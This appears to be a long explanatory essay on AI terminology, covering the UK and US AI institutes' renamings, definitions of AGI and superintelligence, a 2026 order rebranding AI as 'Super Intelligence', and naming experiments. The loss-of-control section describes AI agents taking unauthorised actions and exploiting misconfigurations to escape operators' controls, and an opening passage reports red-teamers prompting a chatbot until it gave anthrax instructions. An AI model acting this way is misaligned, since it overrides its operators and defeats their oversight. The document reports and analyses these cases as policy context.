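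Staff at the British institute work in roughly this way when they act as attackers. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four of them used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it told them how to make anthrax. The same chatbot would probably have seemed harmless if they had tested it only on a sample of ordinary conversations.

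The second difference is which harms each word covers. "Safety" can cover any harm, while governments usually use "security" for threats to the nation. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* explained the British change in this way, describing "safety" as slightly wider because it also covered misinformation and effects on society.

Whether a risk involves an adversary is independent of whether it threatens the nation. A criminal who clones a pensioner's voice to empty her bank account is an adversary but no threat to the nation, while an AI system that shuts down the power grid by mistake threatens the nation without any adversary. The British institute's "security" includes voice-cloning fraud, because its remit covers fraud and other crimes, but Lutnick's list of risks did not include it.

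"AI security" also has a third meaning, protecting AI systems themselves from attack. Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier criticised AI researchers for misusing the word "safety", raised this meaning when the British institute changed its name. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) pointed out that advanced models have vulnerabilities of their own and that adversaries can extract sensitive training data. She worried that "security" would be misused too, with armed forces adopting such models after only "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" carried out "under the banner of security". She wanted safety engineers to evaluate these models independently, insulated from partnerships with industry.

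### Where loss of control falls

Losing control of an AI can be seen as either a safety problem or a security problem. It resembles an accident because no outsider is attacking and the developers don't want it to happen. But an AI with a goal its developers never intended may search for gaps in their defences, as a human attacker would. *Risk Areas*, an online summary of a report on the safety and security of AGI, sorts dangers by who the adversary is: nobody when the AI causes harm without realising it, the user in cases of misuse, and the AI itself in cases of misalignment, which on this view is a security problem.

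American agencies have since adopted something similar. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published advice on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI is the source of a control incident. If an agent follows instructions planted by a hacker, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so those actions are not the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore excludes human adversaries, but the remedies come largely from security. The agencies advise developers to restrict what agents can reach, monitor them, and expect them to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

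Judged by its harms, loss of control is a national security issue if the damage is large enough. A government that narrows "safety" to "security" can therefore keep working on loss of control or drop it, and it's impossible to tell which from the name alone.

At first some observers thought that Britain had dropped its work on the risk of AI escaping human control. On the day of the announcement, Meyer wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be concentrating on AI "running amok". But Kyle's letter cited an international scientific report and warned that risks might come not only from malicious people but also "from the models themselves". He said that Britain must not ignore them. By May, techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, was describing human control of AI as a "crucial risk area" in the institute's research.

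In the United States, the word "demonstrable" made it harder to include the risk of an AI escaping its developer's control. The centre could measure a model's skill at hacking, but in June 2025 such an escape was still largely a prediction. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the danger was no longer purely hypothetical, and the advice on control incidents came out three months later. Officials presented it as progress on a recommendation from 2025, so the attack may not have been the only cause.

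### What changed at the British institute

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but his department announced in the same press release that this work would no longer include bias. Both statements could be roughly true if the institute had done very little work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, defended the new name on similar grounds, saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

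Hogarth was probably right about where most of the AI Safety Institute's effort went. The summit that launched the institute concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and crime and security were already part of the institute's remit. But the remit also included effects on society. The institute appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as research director for this work, and Meyer reported that it had invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services. Birtwistle was also right that the government had promised to study these harms and was now withdrawing part of that promise.

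The institute's agenda after the renaming is better evidence of what changed than either man's description. The AI Security Institute lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The table compares these with the institute's original remit and the American centre's duties.

| Subject | British remit in 2023 | British agenda after the change | American remit after June 2025 |
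|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and other crime | Included under misuse | Has its own team | Not named |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Not named, but the subject of advice in 2026 |
| Effects on society | Included | Included as "societal resilience" | Not named |
| Manipulation and misinformation | Included | Partly included as "human influence" | Only malign foreign influence |
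| Bias | Included | Excluded | Not named |

Little of this agenda follows from a strict reading of "security". The AI Security Institute's societal resilience team is concerned with schools whose staff can't cope with pupils' use of AI, and with people who rely on incorrect answers for important decisions. Neither problem requires an adversary. The institute's research areas also include alignment, which it describes as how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and the control of systems that are "somewhat misaligned". It has put more than £15 million into grants for research on solutions.

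The AI Security Institute's publications are similarly mixed. In spring 2026 it published work on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In May, fifteen months after removing "safety" from its name, the institute used the word in a headline announcing a collaboration with Microsoft to "strengthen frontier AI safety".

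The institute has also grown. In February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). *The Indian Express* put its workforce at roughly 100 in 2026 and its government backing at £360 million. Because the 2026 figure counts all employees, the research staff may not have quadrupled. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reported that ministers promised a further £120 million in October 2026, citing cyber and biological threats. The new name may have made this money easier to request, but ministers could also point to a year of alarming incidents, so there's no way to tell how much the name contributed.

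The institute's greatest difficulty in 2026 was getting access to new models, which had nothing to do with its name. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October the British minister for AI said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An institute that depends on foreign companies for access can lose much of its work even if its remit stays the same.

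### What changed at the American centre

In its first year under the new name, the American centre had a more commercial agenda. In March 2026, NIST (2026) gave it five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Four of the five concern markets or rivals, which supports Carvao's reading better than FedScoop's.

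Yet the centre kept testing models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre examine their models before release. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions.

A more serious change followed in June 2026, a year after the renaming. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, and had made it withdraw its announcement of the three agreements. The centre continued to evaluate models internally. Analysts expected that security agencies, if they gained more control, would be less willing than a civilian centre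 to share findings.

The halt may not have been immediate or complete. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But by August, members of Congress were asking why reports had stopped appearing.

The centre was also short of leaders and money. In April the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment, and his successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent director and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that politicians would alter or suppress its findings, while others thought that closer ties to the president might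 bring it more money. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Carson's worry about resources and authority had proved more useful than most arguments about the name.

The American centre stopped publishing its assessments although its name had never included "security", while the British institute put "Security" in its name and continued to publish. This is evidence against blaming the secrecy on the move from "safety" to "security", even though security agencies are used to keeping secrets. The disagreement in Washington was over which officials should control the evaluation of models, and it could have happened under any name.

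The centre's second renaming is an even clearer example of a name changing separately from a remit. In autumn 2026, after a presidential order on what officials should call AI, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's list of its duties is almost word for word the one Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

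## "AGI" and "superintelligence": from research terms to an official name for all AI

The presidential order that renamed the American centre took the word "superintelligence" from AI-risk research, where it had meant a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean everything that US law counts as artificial intelligence, including junk-mail filters. Companies had already been broadening the word's meaning, as they had with "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), the usual name for the stage before superintelligence.

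### The research definitions

In 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, repeated this definition in September 2026. Because it requires both a wide range of abilities and a large lead over humans, it excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster and a machine that is only slightly better than the best human at everything. Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted in Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*, keeps both conditions but compares the machine with humans in general instead of the best of them. Neither definition specifies how the machine works or what goals it has.

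"AGI" has no agreed definition, and three of the best-known ones measure different things.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only answers questions, however well, might fail this test because it isn't autonomous. The definition also seems to include physical work, which would require good robots. And the standard can move, because the price of a task usually falls when machines take it over, so the work that remains economically valuable is increasingly the work machines can't do.

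Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). A system is at level 1 if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and at level 2 if it matches or beats the median skilled adult. Levels 3 and 4 require reaching the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a level 5 system outperforms everyone. They rate generality separately, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can reach level 5 in its own field without being AGI. They call a general system at level 5 "artificial superintelligence", without Bostrom's condition that it exceed humans by a wide margin. They put ChatGPT at level 1, "Emerging AGI", so by their scale AGI already existed in 2023 but had not reached level 2.

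*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, draws on psychology to compare an AI with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost no points for storing long-term memories. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system that could never remember anything new might still score 90%. The total measures how much of human cognition a system matches, but doesn't show whether it could do a job.

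A model that did excellent legal work but couldn't remember its clients from one day to the next would not get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. It might reach level 2 or 3 on the DeepMind scale. It would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter only if it could also do most other paid work.

### How contracts and marketing changed both words

The vagueness of "AGI" became a commercial problem when OpenAI put the term into a contract. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology, but the licence excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of a non-profit organisation, but it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

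In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but it measures profit instead. A narrow system that sold advertisements extremely well might pass, while a general system that OpenAI gave away would fail.

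OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. They hadn't found a better definition of AGI, but much less money now depended on the definition. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if the panel verified that AGI had arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI before then.

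Two months before the revision, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people defined it in different ways. Definitions did vary, but his company was also renegotiating a contract in which the term mattered a great deal.

Companies had meanwhile begun to use "superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that November. Sutskever seems to have meant roughly what Bostrom did. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote of "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals, which makes it sound like a consumer product. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, hoped for "medical superintelligence". By Bostrom's definition this is a contradiction, because a machine that excels only at medicine is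 too narrow, like the chess program.

### The order of 29 September 2026

In September 2026 Donald Trump polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, about what to call AI, and "super intelligence" beat alternatives including "superior", "extreme" and "supreme", according to Origo's *Trump menetelése folytatódik* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the BBC. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use the new name. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

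The order has three main parts, which readers can find in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*:

- *Usage.* Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting", which the order doesn't explain.
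- *Definition.* For now, the new terms cover whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, a collection of federal laws, defines as artificial intelligence.
- *Legislation.* Within 60 days, by 28 November, the president's science adviser must send him a proposed legal definition of Super Intelligence. He must also say whether it should modify, expand or replace the definition of AI, and which other laws Congress would have to amend.

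Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. Only Congress can change the legal definition, and the order doesn't say whether the public will see the proposal.

Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) says that any changes to the definition would probably reach the laws that authorise federal AI research and the development of standards. It also warns that federal terms might diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. The same product could then be called SI in one document and AI in another, with slightly different definitions.

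The order's reasons for the new name don't match its definition. Its first section bases the name on the abilities of "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced models, but the definition covers every system in the statute, including very simple ones. The science adviser's proposal is supposed to reflect the abilities in the first section, so it may well be narrower. But if Congress then restricted "Super Intelligence" to advanced systems, agencies would need another name for the rest, and the order directs them to stop using "artificial intelligence".

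### A spam filter and a superior mind

The official definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The statute, which NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes with one word changed, covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect "real or virtual environments". Such systems perceive their environment, turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options.

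A spam filter that learns from examples does all of this, so it is Super Intelligence. Its owner sets the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. The filter takes in messages and users' complaints, builds a statistical model from them, and estimates the probability that a new message is junk. If the estimate is above, say, 95%, it moves the message to another folder. An older filter that blocks every message containing a word from a typed list probably isn't Super Intelligence, because its model came from a person rather than from automated analysis. Neither filter is close to superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

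A current frontier model also fits the statute easily. It is better than most people in many fields and better than nearly anyone in a few. But Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that such models still invent facts, misunderstand instructions and make mistakes in multi-step tasks. That is hard to reconcile with far surpassing humans in almost every field.

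A hypothetical system that is far better than humans at everything would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. But it also has the best chance of falling outside the order's definition, because AI-risk researchers worry most about a machine that pursues objectives nobody gave it. A lawyer could answer that the statute only requires that a system *can* work towards human-defined objectives, whatever else it does, so the definition probably covers such a machine.

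### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech to the United Nations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-majority Congress.

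The bill's supporters have explained its central term, artificial superintelligence, in more than one way. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary of the bill quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that people could easily modify to do so.

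Both definitions are broader than Bostrom's. The press release doesn't require a large margin, and because of its "or", a system that can only design viruses would count if the viruses were deadly enough. The summary's word "match" lowers the standard to something like AGI. The table shows how much these differences matter for a current frontier model.

| Definition | Spam filter that learns | Current frontier model | System far better than humans at everything |
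|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | No | Yes |
| The order's Super Intelligence | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| The bill, as in the press release | No | Open to dispute | Yes |
| The bill, as in the summary | No | Quite possibly | Yes |

A court would apply the bill's own definition, so nobody would go to prison for running a spam filter. Where other laws define the order's terms differently, those definitions also take precedence. The ambiguity instead causes harm in political debate, and it had already done so before Trump signed the order.

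At the United Nations, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, which described him as plainly unaware of the word's technical meaning. Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people and added, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". If Trump only meant AI, Casar was attacking him for a promise he hadn't made. They still disagreed, since Trump had also refused to slow the development of the most advanced systems. But a voter who heard both men would have had trouble telling what the disagreement was, because "Super Intelligence" sounds the same as "superintelligence", just as "Friendly" sounds the same as "friendly".

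Either side could now exploit the confusion. An opponent of the bill could say that it bans super intelligence and let people think that hospitals would have to switch off software that reads X-rays. A supporter could say that the White House officially favours building superintelligence. Applying the order's wording to the bill would also rename the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence the Department of Super Intelligence, even though its job would be to enforce a ban on superintelligence.

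### A report on the risks of "SI"

Tom's Guide asks readers to imagine a government report on the risks of "super intelligence", which could be about today's chatbots, agents that act on people's behalf, or a future system more intelligent than any human. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the force must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027.

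Suppose the report says that existing laws can deal with most risks from SI. This may be true if SI includes every spam filter and shopping recommendation, but somebody who knows Bostrom's sense of the term would think the claim was about machines far more intelligent than people. A warning that SI might escape human control could be a serious statement about a few advanced systems, but it sounds silly if SI also includes spam filters.

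The order allows writers to describe specific systems by what they can do, for example "models that find and exploit software flaws without help". But officials no longer have a convenient name for Bostrom's concept, unless they write "superintelligence" as one word and rely on readers to notice the spelling.

The White House has used the new name in more than one sense. On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments. Its subtitle refers to "Frontier Responsibilities", and its commitments include monitoring models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Here "Super Intelligence" seems to mean the most capable existing models, a much narrower definition than the order's and a much broader one than Bostrom's.

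### The White House's reasons and its critics

Trump objects mainly to the word "artificial", which he says makes the technology "sound fake". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that he compared it to "fake news" and proposed calling the media "artificial news" instead. The official fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, says the old name implies that machines merely imitate or automate human intelligence, while the new one conveys what they can really do.

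Trump is partly right about "artificial". The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or real but made by people, as in artificial light, and a newcomer can't tell which sense applies. But in both senses it means that people made the thing. "Super intelligence" loses that meaning and could just as well describe an exceptionally clever person.

The argument from capabilities is weaker. According to the order, today's technology far exceeds what people envisioned when the field got its name seventy years ago. But the researchers who introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence", in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Ten years later, Good wrote about machines that would far surpass any human. Even if the order were right about the history, that would only show that some systems deserve a grander name.

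Most of the academic critics made a version of this complaint. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports that Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the BBC that the new name "exaggerates the current capacities of AI". Origo reports similar doubts from the computer scientist Kokil Jaidka, who said that not every current AI platform is superintelligent, and from Ben Leong of the National University of Singapore, who expected specialists to reserve "SI" for something more advanced than today's AI. Leong's reply is the most practical because it identifies who loses by the change. People who study a possible future technology still need a name for it after its name has been given to today's AI.

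Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought developers had every interest in calling their products "super, hyper, superior and whatnot intelligence", but that this was "just marketing". *Hindustan Times* also saw the order as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. It cited a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter controls on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order doesn't mention public opinion, but its phrase "limitless opportunities" is easier to explain as promotion than definition.

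### Who uses the new name

Federal agencies complied quickly. The State Department told its diplomats to say "super intelligence" in all communications before Trump signed the order, according to an email that the Associated Press obtained and Reporter.gr described. In October, a cable extended the rule to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the cable exempted legal language and historical records.

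A more detailed Navy memo, quoted in Simkins (2026), *A 'super' rebrand*, applies the new name to operation orders, wargame documents and reports to Congress, among other things. Senior commanders had 30 days to review their public releases, internal websites and presentations, and then had to report that they had done so. The Navy will still cite laws as Congress wrote them. It didn't answer when Simkins asked what would happen to someone who wrote "artificial intelligence".

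In their notice of 23 October, the National Institutes of Health, which fund much of America's medical research, quote the statutory definition but change "Artificial intelligence systems" to "[Super] intelligence systems". Careful readers can tell from the square brackets that the word isn't in the original. The notice refers questions to the Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer.

The change also reached PubMed, the NIH database that researchers use to find medical papers. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, the medical journal BMJ reported that PubMed had told its users about the new terminology and that scientists had criticised this. One biologist complained in Pharyngula's *He’s polluting everything* (2026) that the announcement appeared with every article he looked at. Many PubMed users don't work for the American government, or even live in the United States, so the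 new name reached people well beyond the officials bound by the order.

The abbreviation "SI" already had another meaning at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of the renamed centre. It is the international abbreviation for the metric system, whose units the institute is responsible for explaining to Americans. A search for "SI" on the institute's website may now return pages about either metric units or AI.

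Searching for "AI" has become unreliable too. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) warns companies that a federal document that doesn't mention artificial intelligence may be using the new name. A researcher counting references to "AI" in government reports could easily and wrongly conclude that officials lost interest in the subject in October 2026. The government has kept the old name in at least one prominent place, the web address ai.gov.

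Adoption outside the government has been uneven. Six companies signed an accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title, but that doesn't show they have changed how they describe their own products. Even specialist publications differ. *National Law Review* calls the government's new website "SI-powered", while MeriTalk, which covers federal technology, calls it "AI-powered".

Foreign governments have shown little enthusiasm for the new name. Trump claimed that President Xi Jinping of China seemed to prefer it, but Xi hadn't endorsed it publicly, and he and his officials kept using the established term in Chinese statements. Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said Canadians weren't at all keen on renaming things.

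Google searches for "super intelligence" in the United States roughly tripled at one point after the order and then settled down, with no similar rise worldwide. TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* takes the searches as a sign that the American public likes the new name. But people often search for a phrase because they have seen it in the news and don't know what it means, so the figures show that Americans noticed the change but don't show that they started using the new name.

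Large American news organisations have mostly kept "AI". Newsbeast, citing Forbes, reports that "artificial intelligence" is still the correct term in the Associated Press's style guide, which many newspapers follow. On 8 October Trump said that the White House considered anyone who used the term "THE ENEMY!" He later asked when The Wall Street Journal would adopt "SI", and promised to ban "AI" officially from all relevant documents "and everything else", although the order he had signed does not give him the power to ban it from newspapers.

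## Do names matter? Experiments, the nanotechnology precedent and the choice of response

Trump thought the word "artificial" made AI sound fake, and Muehlhauser thought "Singularity" made people wrongly think his institute followed Kurzweil. Researchers can test such claims about how people react to words by describing the same thing to different people and changing only its name.

### Experiments that change only the name

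Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two such experiments on terms for systems that make decisions or help people make them. In the first, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence". They got no description of the system, so they rated whatever the term brought to mind.

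The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar people found the system and 36% in how easily they could picture it. It explained less of the variation in how competent (18%), controllable (14%), humanlike (14%) and complex (11%) the system seemed. A system called "artificial intelligence" seemed less familiar, less controllable and more humanlike than one called a "computer program".

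These are large effects, but the ten terms aren't exact synonyms. Unlike an algorithm, a computer has a shape, so people who found "computer" easier to picture were responding to what the word means. The term made no significant difference when the same participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans led participants to read every term as just "not a human".

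In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system in a factory tells Chris which machine part to check. In the other, a system at a customer service centre evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls. Each story used one of six terms for the system or replaced it with a human manager, and people rated the decision on scales from 1 to 7.

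| Rating | Average for the lowest-rated term | Average for the highest-rated term |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, when the system evaluates Chris | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| Trust, when it assigns him work | 4.60 | 5.28 |
| Fairness, when it evaluates Chris | 3.00 | 4.05 |
| Fairness, when it assigns him work | 5.56 | 5.91 |

A different name could therefore raise trust by more than a point on a seven-point scale. The system's job mattered more, since even the least trusted term in the factory scored higher than the most trusted one at the service centre. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the highest ratings for evaluating Chris but the lowest for assigning him work, so no term was best for both jobs. The term had no effect on people's average answer to seven questions about whether the procedure was just.

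The stories came from an earlier study by Lee, who had called the system an "algorithm" and found that people trusted it with work assignments about as much as they trusted a manager. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot". With "artificial intelligence", and even with Lee's own word, "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. Somebody repeating Lee's study could therefore have confirmed or contradicted it depending on the word they chose. The words' effects may still have differed only slightly, because a difference that passes a significance test can be only a little larger than one that fails it.

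Nobody in either experiment used a real system, so the results measure what people say rather than what they do. The participants came from a paid-survey website and knew hardly anything about the system except its name. Langer and colleagues suggest that the effect might shrink if people also learned, for example, that the system had been right in 95% of cases.

### Tests of the field's own words

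In *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, the research group Rethink Priorities measured public reactions to some of the names that people in AI risk actually use, including "AI safety", "longtermism" and "effective altruism" (EA, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good). The group complained that people had argued about these names "almost entirely in the absence of empirical data".

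In one study, "AI safety", "pandemic preparedness" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" were about equally popular. "Climate change", "effective altruism" and "effective giving" came next, and "longtermism" came last. According to an automated summary of the results, people preferred specific causes to broad concepts. Rethink Priorities corrected this, because a broad concept had tied for first place and a specific cause, climate change, had done no better than effective altruism.

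People can like a name without understanding it or wanting to do anything about its subject. Somebody may like "AI safety" because they want self-driving cars to stop crashing, in which case the term is popular partly because its meaning is diluted. Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, the proposal for this research, also listed persuasiveness and interest as separate things to measure.

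Other researchers have tested whole messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents that compared extinction with nearer harms from AI. It concludes that talking to the public directly about existential risk won't build the movement its authors want. It also calls the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about "the risk of extinction from AI" apparently the most successful attempt so far to get public and media attention. Both can be true because a frightening statement can get attention without persuading people to join a campaign.

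The public response to that statement shows why it's hard to isolate the effect of one word. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a poll in which 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed may have objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war while still worrying about AI. To measure the effect of "extinction", a poll would have to compare the statement with a version that changes only that word.

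Even a well-controlled experiment can fail to find an effect because its measurements are too crude. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a good precaution against this. Participants answer questions about AI, read one of five packets of texts, and answer again. Four packets each describe one of two kinds of AI system, in language that either does or doesn't make it sound human. The fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, contains articles about severe, large-scale risks. If the Doomsday packet changes people's answers and humanlike language doesn't, the researchers can be more confident that the language has little effect. If neither changes anything, the experiment may be unable to detect a change.

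In an American experiment reported in *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra found that "climate justice" generally got the lowest ratings for familiarity, concern and urgency among Democrats, Republicans and everyone else. People who found a term unfamiliar were generally less likely to express concern, support policies or be willing to eat less red meat. The researchers recommend familiar terms and doubt that new terminology is the key to action. Unfamiliarity may not have caused the lack of concern, as people who don't follow a subject tend to know fewer of its terms. But every new name starts out unfamiliar, so renaming a cause risks reducing concern about it.

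These all test public opinion, which matters to a senator or a campaign group. They reveal much less about recruits, donors and researchers, who are rare in the general population. If one person in a thousand might work on the mathematics of AI risk, a survey of 1,063 people will include about one of them. A name that most people find dull or strange could still be the best at attracting such people.

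A direct test would send researchers the same job advertisement under one of two names and count the replies. If 5% replied under one name and 7% under the other, the experimenter would need about 2,200 researchers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A small institute would struggle to find that many suitable people, which may be why arguments about recruitment still depend on anecdotes.

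Experts may not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that their exposure to safety concepts was limited. The survey defined "AGI" for them as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists, a higher standard than most definitions set. Their answers depend on that definition, but readers can at least see which one they were given.

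### What happened to "nanotechnology"

The history of "nanotechnology" shows what can happen over several decades when a speculative term attracts a lot of money. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler used the word for technology based on "molecular assemblers", machines that would build things by moving reactive molecules into precise positions. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler imagined that assemblers could build anything without pollution, make people almost immortal and let them colonise the solar system. But he also warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth. His subject therefore had much in common with AI risk, including the mixture of enormous promise and danger.

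Drexler wasn't the first to use the word "nanotechnology". In *From Nanotech to Zettatech* (2003), he acknowledged that a Japanese author had used it in the early 1970s to describe, among other things, the precision polishing of glass. In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (2013), Rip and Voß identify that author as Taniguchi and note that people cite him without adopting his definition.

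During the 1990s, many scientists working at the nanometre scale didn't care about the word "nanotechnology" and were happy to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. When the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope won a Nobel Prize in 1986, neither the press release nor their acceptance speech mentioned nanotechnology, but people later listed the prize as a highlight in the field's history.

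The word "nanotechnology" became valuable in early 2000, when President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which brought together research funding from many federal agencies. Foresight Institute's *An overview of nanotechnology* quotes the initiative's aim as understanding and controlling matter at "between approximately 1 and 100 nanometers" (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Drexler had defined the word by how things are made, whereas the NNI defined it mostly by how small they are. A stain-resistant coating containing tiny particles can meet the NNI's definition but has nothing to do with Drexler's.

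Research institutes and journals put "nanotechnology" in their names. Rip and Voß cite a count of 18 "nano-journals" by 1998. By 2010 publishers had launched 165, of which 142 were still appearing. The count shows how popular the prefix became but doesn't distinguish new research from old research with a new label, and Drexler thought there was a lot of relabelling. Counting papers on "AI alignment" to measure the field's growth will have the same problem.

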